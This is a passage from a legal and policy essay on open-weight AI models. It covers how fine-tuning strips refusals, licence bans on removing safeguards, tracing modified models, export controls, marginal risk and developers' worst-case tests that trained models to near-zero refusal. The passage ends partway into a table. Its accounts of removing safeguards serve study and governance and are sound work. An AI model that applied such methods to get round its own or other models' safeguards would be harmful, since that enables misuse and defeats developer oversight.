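O'Brien and colleagues reply that the data may be the expensive part, because the attacker needs accurate text about exactly what the developer removed. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 producing the documents and test questions for the harmless stand-in that O'Brien's team used. The team estimates that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, though it admits that nobody has measured how good the data needs to be. This barrier would shrink if other AI models could supply the data cheaply.

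Critics can also argue that only one person has to do the work of removing a safeguard. A skilled modifier can upload the result, and everyone else can download it for free. This has happened with refusals, and it largely defeats the purpose of making them slightly harder to remove. The argument is weaker for dangerous biology. An unrestricted chatbot attracts users and little official attention, whereas a model that someone has visibly trained on weapons research would give hosts and the police a good reason to act. Some people able to build such a model would also not want to share it.

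No safeguard can stop an attacker with enough money to train a new model without it. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude such attackers from their tests for this reason. As training gets cheaper, more people will be able to do this, so a safeguard mostly delays misuse. The value of that delay depends on what others do in the meantime. For example, the American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA do not take full effect until October 2027, and delaying the spread of dangerous knowledge by even a year or two would let more of that system start working first.

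The case for making safeguards harder to remove is therefore reasonably good for safeguards that withhold knowledge that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and poor for general refusals. It is strongest when the safeguard costs the developer little and barely affects ordinary users, as with the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

### What reasonable care could require today

A developer is not negligent for leaving out a safeguard that doesn't work. On the evidence so far, a court would have little reason to fault a lab for not using TAR, which makes the model worse and still fails against some attacks. The same is true of the other defences Hossain and colleagues tested, at least where the complaint is that one of them would have stopped a deliberate attack.

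A lab has less excuse for not filtering its training data when the model is strong in biology. Suppose pretraining costs $5 million and filtering adds 1 per cent, or $50,000. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the filter is worth its price under Learned Hand's test if it reduces the chance of that disaster by more than 1 in 20,000. A court would also have to count the engineers' time and the loss to doctors and biologists who need the missing knowledge. Even so, a lab that had never considered filtering would struggle to defend itself. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranked training data selection as one of the two most important ways to manage the risks, but noted that no current method can guarantee safety.

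A full-access audit, the other method it ranked as highly, gives testers the weights so they can fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such tests before release. As in the *T.J. Hooper* case, industry custom would not necessarily excuse a lab that skips them, especially now that Hossain and colleagues have published a toolkit that anyone can download and run on a new model.

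A lab testing a safeguard should try more than one attack and many settings, report the worst result as well as the average, and check that the tampered model is still capable enough to be dangerous. It should also test the model with access to outside information. Ideally, someone other than the safeguard's designers would do the testing. If the tampered model could give serious help with a weapon, and filtering had not solved the problem, the lab would have to keep the weights private or at least delay full release.

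These standards do not help the visitor much in the deliberate version of the boiler case, because no refusal safeguard in these tests would reliably have stopped the hobbyist. Under the AI LEAD Act, she would also struggle to identify a reasonable alternative design. She can still argue that the lab should not have published the weights at all, but that argument is hard to win when the model is a general chat model that knows about boilers.

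Her position is slightly better in the accidental version, because she could cite Booster and CRL as evidence that a lab can make its model less fragile under careless or harmless training. The gains varied between models, though, and neither defence has been shown to prevent bad repair advice. A warning and a simple test would have been easier for the lab to provide and more likely to help.

### What would change the standard

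A defence would settle the question for refusals if outsiders searched thoroughly for attacks and could not break it, on a model as large as the leading open-weight ones and with little loss of general ability. The outsiders would need to state how much money and effort they had spent, so that a court could compare this with what a real attacker might spend. Once such a defence was public and affordable, a lab that left it out would have to explain why, and the visitor would have the alternative design that she now lacks.

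Developers need evidence on how well filtering works in much larger models that can search the web and use tools, from tests that are closer to real dangerous tasks than multiple-choice questions are. If the missing knowledge remained hard to restore in those tests, filtering would become a normal part of careful development for any model with advanced scientific ability. If large models could work out the missing facts from related subjects, or if attackers could easily get the data to replace them, developers could no longer rely on filtering to justify releasing a dangerous model.

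## Whether licences bind modifiers and whether modifiers can be found

Since fine-tuning can defeat a model's refusals, a developer that wants people to leave them in place has to rely on the law. Most open-weight models come with a licence, which states what others may do with the weights. A licence can forbid removing safeguards, but the ban achieves little unless a court would enforce it and somebody can find the person who broke it. The visitor also has to identify the hobbyist before she can collect anything.

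### What the licences say

*Permissive* licences allow almost everything. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work "without restriction" if they keep the copyright notice. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* shows that Moonshot kept that wording when it released Kimi K2 in 2025. Apache 2.0 adds a patent licence, but it doesn't limit what people may do with the work either.

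*Use-restricted* licences allow copying and modification but forbid certain uses. The OpenRAIL-M licence (RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence") from the research collaboration BigScience (2022) bans 13 uses, including breaking the law, exploiting children, spreading falsehoods to harm people and giving medical advice.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires users to follow the separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans military use and malware, among other things. Users also agree not to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Of the licences compared here, only Meta's clearly forbids what the hobbyist did in the deliberate version of the boiler case.

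Moonshot wrote a new licence for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights it released in July 2026. Willison (2026) recalls in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K2's licence added only one condition to the MIT text, requiring very large commercial products to display the model's name. The K3 licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, keeps a similar condition. It also requires any company that sells access to the model, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months, to sign a separate agreement first. It expressly permits fine-tuning, and its only rule on harmful use is that licensees must comply with the law.

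| Licence | Limits on harmful use | What must go with each copy | Can the developer end it for misuse? | Developer's liability to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | The notice | No provision | Disclaims all |
| Apache 2.0 | None | The licence and a note of changed files | No provision | Disclaims most |
| OpenRAIL-M | 13 banned uses | The licence, a note of changed files and the same bans | No provision, and the copyright licence is "irrevocable" | Disclaims most |
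| Llama 4 | A long use policy | The agreement and a "Built with Llama" label | Yes, and the user must then delete the model | Excludes lost profits and indirect or punitive damages |
| Kimi K3 | Use must be lawful | The notice | No provision | Disclaims all |

The disclaimers protect developers against people who accepted the licence. The visitor did not accept it, so she can still sue the lab. Under terms like Meta's, the lab could then ask the hobbyist to reimburse it, because users promise to cover claims that third parties bring over their use of the model. But Meta does not list this promise among the clauses that survive termination, so a modifier could argue that the promise ended when Meta ended his licence.

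An unusual clause in OpenRAIL-M requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. If the lab found that ordinary fine-tuning weakened its model's refusals and published a version that resisted this better, the hobbyist would have to try to switch. The clause also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but that right is of little use when the model is stored on somebody else's computer.

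In the deliberate version, the hobbyist would break Meta's terms. He could comply fully with OpenRAIL-M or the K3 licence, since neither mentions removing safeguards. The landlord's sabotage would violate both if their terms applied to him. In the accidental version, the hobbyist probably breaks none of the five. Meta bans only intentional removal, and its policy requires modifiers to disclose only the dangers they know about.

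### Most popular models carry no use restrictions

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 307 (61.4 per cent) had permissive licences, and 223 of those used Apache 2.0. Only 106 models (21.2 per cent) came with an acceptable use policy, and 75 stated no licence at all.

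Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, show how a licence and a usage policy can conflict. Alibaba publishes a usage policy on its website, but it releases most of these models under Apache 2.0, and their Hugging Face pages don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such a policy, because it grants broad rights unconditionally, doesn't require anyone to accept it, and sets out a complete list of conditions for passing copies on. Someone who removes a Qwen model's refusals can therefore cite a licence that allows it.

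Permissive licences are common partly because the software world has long defined openness by the absence of use restrictions. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, explains each clause in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Clause 5 forbids licences from discriminating against any person or group, and clause 6 forbids them from restricting use in any field, such as business or genetic research. The stated purpose of clause 6 is to keep commercial users in the community. It has no exception for dangerous fields, so a licence that banned only work on biological weapons would not meet the definition.

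The practical argument for this strictness is that programmers combine components from many sources, and if every author added a private list of banned uses, anyone building a product would have to obey all the lists at once. But it means that a developer who wants to call a model open source must give up any contractual say over harmful use. Clause 10 adds to the difficulty by ruling out licences that depend on a click to accept, even though a click is the best evidence that the user agreed to the terms. The reason for the rule is that copies often travel by routes where no pop-up can appear.

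### Whether anyone owns the weights

Even a well-written ban may have no legal force. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that most restrictions on open-weight models are probably unenforceable, because the developer may not own anything it can license.

Copyright protects human expression and excludes procedures and systems. Henderson and Lemley think a model's weights may be a purely functional procedure, which would put them outside copyright. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) also treats them as functional. American courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights.

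Ownership matters because an open licence gives permission for copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. If someone breaks a condition of that permission, the owner can sue for infringement even if the copier never agreed to the terms. An American appeals court applied this reasoning to open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008. The licence from BigCode, a project that builds code-writing models, makes obeying its use restrictions "a condition to the grants", wording that would help a copyright owner sue for infringement. But if nobody owns a copyright in the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and breaking the condition has no consequence under copyright law.

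Henderson and Lemley also considered federal laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks as substitutes, but they expect neither to help developers much. A developer can't easily accuse someone of breaking in for downloading a file that the developer had put on a public website.

### The argument from contract

Defenders of licences can reply that if the hobbyist clicked "I accept" to get the weights, he made a contract, and courts enforce many contracts about things that nobody owns. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD and resold the listings online, although the licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still held him to the licence.

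Other courts have been less willing, because federal copyright law can override a contract claim that would give a company the same control as a copyright. Judges disagree about when this happens. In 2022 another appeals court threw out a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Meta's agreement sends disputes to California, where a federal judge ruled in 2024 that copyright law overrode the social network X's terms against copying public posts.

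A ban on removing safeguards resembles copyright less than a ban on copying does, so courts may be more likely to enforce it. Henderson and Lemley expect responsible-use terms to do better than terms against building a competing model, but they still think enforcement will be difficult. McCabe wants courts to hesitate before enforcing contracts that give a company exclusive control over what copyright deliberately leaves free. That objection is strongest when a developer is protecting its market, and weaker when it is trying to keep a model from helping people commit crimes.

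It is also hard to prove that the hobbyist agreed to the licence. Under Meta's terms, using the model counts as acceptance, but Chae and colleagues note that American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. If the hobbyist got his copy of the weights from a stranger, he may never have seen the terms.

The problem grows with each further copy, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenRAIL-M tries to solve this by requiring everyone who shares the model to impose the same bans on the next recipient, but the people most likely to ignore a licence are also the least likely to pass it on. If the hobbyist leaves the bans out, he breaches his own licence, but the firm that downloads his version never agreed to them.

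A successful contract claim might not achieve much anyway. Contract damages normally repay what the other party lost, and a lab loses little money when someone removes the safeguards from a model it gave away. The visitor couldn't sue on the licence, since she was not a party to it, but she could use it as evidence. If the hobbyist had accepted a licence that forbade removing safeguards, that would help show he knew removal was dangerous.

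Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models, with a use policy attached and a grant that covers other legal rights as well as copyright. This would end the contradiction in Qwen's terms, but the developer would still have to discover violations and persuade a court to act. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are unlawful. A statute binds everyone within its territory, whether or not they agreed to any terms, and its limits don't depend on what one company prefers.

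### Whether any developer has enforced a ban

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order against someone for breaking its use terms. The only enforcement they found was account suspension, which works for hosted services but not for downloaded weights. All ten leading companies in Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

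Developers sometimes undermine their own terms. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms prohibited using them for professional advice. A modifier accused of breaking one clause could point out that the developer ignores many breaches of another.

The best-known test came in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's policy already banned military use. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated the policy, but it announced no lawsuit.

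The researchers were easy to find because they had published their work. But to enforce the licence, Meta would have had to sue a foreign army's researchers in California over a free download, then persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. No order could have made the institute delete its copy. A company can also lift its own ban or make exceptions for anyone it chooses, as Meta did within days when it announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

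The case shows that a licence can do little against a foreign state, but a company with customers in California might well stop if Meta threatened to sue. Henderson and Lemley point out that image generators offered easier test cases, because their licences almost universally banned making fake intimate pictures of real people. The developers of those models did not sue the people who made such pictures, but in August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of several websites that used modified open models to make them. He relied on California's unfair-competition statute, so he did not have to show that anyone had accepted a licence.

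California has nevertheless given licences a role in enforcement. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden labels into the content their systems produce, and to require by contract that licensees keep this feature working. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the labels must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This gives the provider power over a business that relies on it for continued access. A licensee that holds open weights must also legally stop using the model, but the provider has no way to make it stop.

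### Tracing a modified model to its source

An investigator may have to establish that a modification took place before anyone can enforce a rule against the modifier. This is fairly easy if the modifier has published the new weights, because the investigator can compare them with the originals. Light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values, while models that different developers trained from scratch have unrelated weights. The comparison can fail if someone trained a new model on the old one's answers, since the new weights need not resemble the old ones.

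Modification is harder to detect when a company keeps the modified weights on its own machines and lets customers see only the output. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether someone has adapted an image generator in this position with LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

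The investigator asks the service for several images from the same prompt. For each image, the investigator estimates how many independent ways it could vary and still look like that model's output. This number differs slightly between models, so the spread of the estimates serves as a signature. The investigator then measures the distance between the service's signature and the original model's, and uses a statistical test to decide whether they match.

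Cheung and colleagues tried this on five adapted models and five unrelated ones, and they report AUROC and F1 scores for each task. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen pair of models correctly, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged models that belong in the category with the share of models in the category that the method flags.

| Task | AUROC | F1 |
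|---|---|---|
| Tell the original model and its adaptations from unrelated models | 0.855 | 0.800 |
| Tell the unmodified original from its adaptations | 1.000 | 0.943 |

In the second task the method ranked every pair correctly, but it misclassified some models because the cut-off had to be chosen without access to the answers. Ten models are also too few to establish an error rate that a court could rely on. The researchers assumed that the modifier used LoRA in the ordinary way, and acknowledge that a sophisticated modifier might adapt the model differently to escape detection.

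Even a low error rate can mislead if the investigator tests widely. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of adapted models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If 50 of 1,000 services run an adapted model, the test will flag 45 of them along with 95 services that don't, so about two-thirds of the flags will be wrong. If the investigator tests only services that have already produced illegal images, and half of those run an adapted model, nine flags in ten will be correct. The method is therefore better suited to checking services already under suspicion than to searching for suspects.

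That use could matter a good deal to the original developer. Cheung and colleagues describe a service that runs a harmful adaptation and blames the original model for the results. The firm in the boiler case might similarly claim to have used the lab's model unchanged. A comparable test for text models could help the lab refute this claim. It would not identify the hobbyist, because it recognises models, not their makers.

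A lab could not identify who modified its model by hiding a mark in the weights, because everyone downloads the same file. The mark would show that the model came from the lab, but not which downloader had changed it. The lab could give each person a differently marked copy, but once someone shared their copy, its mark would no longer reliably identify who had modified it.

### What host records can show

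The best place to look for the hobbyist is the repository that distributed his model, which has records of which account uploaded the files, when, and what the uploader said about the model's origin. In the United States, the visitor could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the host to hand over the account's email address and login records. This would probably work against a hobbyist in the accidental version, who had no reason to hide. Someone who expected trouble could have used a throwaway email address and hidden his IP address.

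It is often easier to find out who uploaded a model than where the model came from. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most popular models had a *model card*, a page describing the model, but developers seldom disclosed in any standard form whether they had used other models to generate training data or feedback. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models are often modified in many stages, in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. If three people had each fine-tuned the model before the firm used it, the visitor would have to work out whose training caused the harm.

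Some licences make modifiers easier to identify. OpenRAIL-M requires prominent notices on changed files, and Meta requires the name of any published model built on Llama to begin with "Llama". Chae and colleagues suggest that developers sign model cards cryptographically, so that anyone could check who issued a card and whether it had since been altered. They also suggest that hosts carry information about a model's ancestry through each round of fine-tuning. Dishonest modifiers would not comply, but a firm choosing between two repair advisers could at least treat missing records as a warning.

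Tracing is also more worthwhile than one might expect from the number of stripped models, because three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Identifying a few people could therefore trace much of the supply.

### Modifiers who cannot pay

If the visitor finds the hobbyist and wins her case, whether she collects anything may depend on his insurance. American home insurance often covers injuries that the policyholder carelessly causes, but usually excludes harm that he intended and harm from running a business. An insurer might therefore cover a hobbyist who misaligned a model by accident, but would probably contest the claim if he had deliberately removed the model's refusals, even though he never meant to hurt the visitor.

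He could also declare bankruptcy. American law lets an individual escape most debts for negligence this way, but not debts for "willful and malicious injury". In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) the Supreme Court held that this exception requires an intent to injure, not just an intentional act that causes injury. Removing a model's refusals is intentional, but a hobbyist who only wanted an unrestricted chatbot probably did not intend anyone to be poisoned, so bankruptcy could erase the visitor's judgment against him.

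Legislators could require people who publish modified models to carry insurance. Insurers would struggle to set a price because nobody has measured how often modified models injure people. Anonymous uploaders would also ignore the requirement. The main alternative is to make the original developer liable.

Licences have more force further along the chain, where the businesses are larger. The newsletter Interconnected notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds the $20 million revenue limit in the K3 licence. Those platforms are easy to find, have money and need to stay on good terms with the developers whose models they sell. Moonshot could use the separate agreement to require them to check customers who run stripped versions. In the public licence, Moonshot uses this leverage only to protect revenue, but such leverage is probably the most practical way for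 an open-weight developer to influence what happens to its model after release.

### Parties abroad and the reach of export controls

If the hobbyist lives in another country, the visitor may not be able to sue him in her own. American courts usually require a defendant to have some deliberate connection to the place where the court sits, and uploading a file for the whole world may not be enough. Even if she wins, no general treaty obliges foreign courts to enforce her judgment. She faces similar obstacles against a foreign lab, unless it does business where she lives, as some do. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving weights away and selling the products and services around them. Those sales may give a court or regulator something to act against.

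Governments can also restrict the export of model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued a rule covering the weights of certain advanced closed models. The National Law Review explains that the rule did not cover published weights because American export law does not cover published software and technology. A model built from published weights was controlled only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The 2.5 × 10²⁵ threshold is about 60 million times the 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations in the hobbyist's training run on plumbing questions. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

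A government can do much more while a model's weights are still private. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) attributes the reversal partly to the availability of comparable models elsewhere.

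The same letter would have had very little effect if Anthropic had already published the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips and rented computing power are plausible chokepoints for the largest models, but not for those that run on a laptop.

A government could instead restrict publication, as the Dutch did when they required Ron Fouchier to get an export licence for his bird flu manuscript. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to verify the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would destroy the openness that makes these models useful. Tech Policy Press reports that some American officials have suggested using export controls and other restrictions against Chinese open models. American law can stop companies in the United States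 from hosting or selling such a model, but people in other countries could still download it and upload modified versions.

Just Security adds that export controls do little about misuse within a country's own borders. They would not affect either version of the boiler case if the lab, the hobbyist and the landlord were all in the same country.

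## How much harm a release adds

Licences and export controls can do little about weights that are already public, so the lab's most important choice is whether to publish at all. The lab's responsibility for that choice depends partly on what the release made possible. If any landlord could have found the same instructions with a quick web search, publishing the model contributed little to the visitor's injury.

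### Marginal risk and its comparison points

A release's *marginal risk* is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defined it through three comparisons in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The open model must pose more risk than a closed one, and more than other technology such as search engines. If the government is considering restricting a release, the new model must also pose more risk than models whose weights are already public.

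The harm attributed to a release can vary greatly with the comparison used. Suppose a novice's chance of carrying out some attack is 1 per cent with a search engine, 3 per cent with a closed model whose safeguards he has to get round, 4 per cent with the best existing open-weight model and 5 per cent with a new one. The new release adds four percentage points compared with web search, but only one compared with what people can already download. The one-point increase is the right measure of this release alone, since without it the novice would use the best existing open-weight model. The four-point increase measures how far AI as a whole has raised the danger, which no single developer caused.

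In the deliberate version of the boiler case, the marginal risk is probably small, because repair manuals and forums explain how safety cut-offs work. In the accidental version, the landlord was not looking for dangerous instructions, and without this assistant he might have called an engineer or asked another assistant. Here, the marginal risk depends on whether another lab's model would have stayed cautious after the same training on plumbing questions. Models differ widely in how easily narrow training misaligns them, so the lab's choice of what to publish could make a real difference. Assessments of marginal risk rarely consider these differences, because they concentrate on deliberate misuse.

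In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to keep monitoring, for example by tracking how long open models take to match closed ones, and to be ready to act. It acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for restricting a model might become available only after its release.

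Some of its findings soon went out of date. It concluded that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. A year later, OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, its label for systems that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

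A developer can get around NTIA's timing problem by attacking its own model before anyone else can. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

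The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. They compared the resulting model with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High level.

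| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Diagnosing failures in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
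| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The training made much less difference in computer security. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of them. On simulated computer networks, every model they tested failed completely unless it had hints.

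OpenAI decided to publish. Its safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capability people could already download.

Two of OpenAI's comparisons could mislead, in opposite directions. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the other open-weight models, which probably exaggerates its lead over them. In the biology tests, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, to approximate the most an attacker could get from a closed model through trickery. Real attackers cannot use that version. If they get less from the public one, gpt-oss adds more to what they can do than the comparison with o3 implies.

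The team also acknowledged that a real attacker might do better than they had. Their training dataset was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work, so the scores don't prove whether a novice could make a weapon.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods because repeating the fine-tuning would have been expensive. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether to release the model. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance but would not tell METR what they were. Outsiders could therefore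 check much of the testing, but not how bad a result would have had to be to stop the release.

### The British and American assessment of Kimi K3

Governments can also test a model before its weights are public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

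In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. The other test is a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) is the source for the leading American models' average ExploitBench score.

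| | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes' main finding was that Kimi K3 was well behind the American models. That is reassuring about its absolute ability, but it is weaker evidence about marginal risk. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public can use those models only with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A weaker model that helps may be more useful to someone planning a crime than a stronger one that refuses.

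Kimi K3 was a clear advance over other open-weight models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes took this to mean that it could break into small, poorly defended company systems once given a way in. It never managed the most serious kind of ExploitBench attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target. The leading American models managed that kind of attack for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

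These results are preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests. The institutes looked only at computer security and reported no attempt to fine-tune the model for attacks, so the results may understate what someone who modified it could achieve. They also could not have delayed the release if the results had been worse.

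### Inkling and staged release

Thinking Machines, an American company that sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, released the weights of its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling in July 2026. Its tests covered a wider range of harms than OpenAI's. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), four outside organisations tested the model for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and attempts to escape human control. The company also fine-tuned versions to bring out their most harmful abilities. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the model did not materially increase risk beyond that already posed by other open-weight models.

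The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". A model no more capable than its rivals could still make misuse easier if it were cheaper, simpler to customise or able to work with images and sound. The company says it considered these features, but gives few figures that would let outsiders check its conclusion.

It defends *staged release* for later models. A developer first gives a limited group access through its own servers, then opens a monitored service to the public, and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. In the meantime, customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, under the same controls as a closed model. Defenders get time to find and repair weaknesses the model could exploit, so the same weights may do less harm a few months later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of access instead of a simple choice between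 open and closed.

The main difficulty is deciding when to move from one stage to the next. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should be enough or how to measure whether defenders are ready. On 5 November it offered its next model, Inkling 2 Small, only through Tinker, and said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside testing. A week is long enough to finish some tests but too short for defenders to repair much. The short gap may not matter for a model that rivals already match on many tasks, but it would matter for a model that could do something new. The company also has a commercial reason to like the middle stage, because customers pay to use Tinker.

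### Whether someone else would have released it anyway

A lab can also argue that if it had kept the weights private, somebody else would have published something just as dangerous. This argument lowers the lab's share of the blame if an equally capable model is already available, costs no more to run and is as easy to modify. Withholding the weights would then have protected nobody, because anyone who misused the lab's model could have used the other one.

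The existence of a comparable model is a weaker excuse for a release when that model is only expected. If criminals using a certain kind of model would cause two serious attacks a year, releasing such a model three months early adds half an attack on average and gives defenders three months less to prepare.

A release can also make later releases more likely. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. A lab cannot fairly excuse its release by pointing to a rival that would have been slower without the lab's help. And if every lab releases because it expects the others to, each can use the others as an excuse, even though all of them could have waited.

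Philosophers have debated a similar case since 1973, when Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but can get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more eager researcher will take it. If only the results matter, George should take the job and work slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores the difference between what George does and what he fails to stop someone else from doing.

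Even judged only by results, the lab's excuse is weaker than George's. George keeps a more eager researcher out by taking the job, but publishing a model leaves all the others available. An attacker can still choose the most dangerous one, so a safer model does not stop him. Publishing a safer model can reduce accidents, though, because a hobbyist builds his repair adviser on one model. If the lab's model keeps its caution after fine-tuning better than the one he would otherwise have used, publishing it makes landlords' visitors safer.

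Courts usually hold a defendant liable only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct, but they make an exception when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire for which a railway was responsible merged with others and burned a man's property. The court held that the railway could be liable even if the other fires would have burned it anyway. It is less clear how a court would treat another lab's model that the attacker could have used but didn't.

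NTIA recommended comparing a release with its alternatives so that regulators would not treat open models more harshly than equally risky technology. It added that the existence of similar models does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one.

### How small additions become large

In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any one of them.

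A rule based only on marginal risk can fail in the same way. Suppose it allows any model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than 5 per cent over the previous best open-weight model. If every developer obeys the rule but goes right up to the limit, the chance doubles after 15 releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1) and is ten times as high after 48 (1.05⁴⁸ ≈ 10.4).

Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as how much a release adds to it. That level seems to be rising fast. In August 2025, none of the models they tested could break into a small simulated network without hints. Eleven months later, Kimi K3 broke into a 32-step one by itself. The networks were different, so the comparison is inexact, but a developer that compared its model only with last month's best would have missed most of the change.

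A fixed reference point would solve much of the problem. Regulators could compare every new model with the best open-weight model available on a set date, or require extra review for any model that reaches a set level of ability, whatever else is available, as American rules do for dangerous biology experiments. A developer whose model crosses the line would have to wait, even if the model was only a small advance on those already released. This is a little unfair to that developer, but no individual developer has a good reason to stop earlier.

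### What a pre-release test must include

| | gpt-oss | Kimi K3 | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
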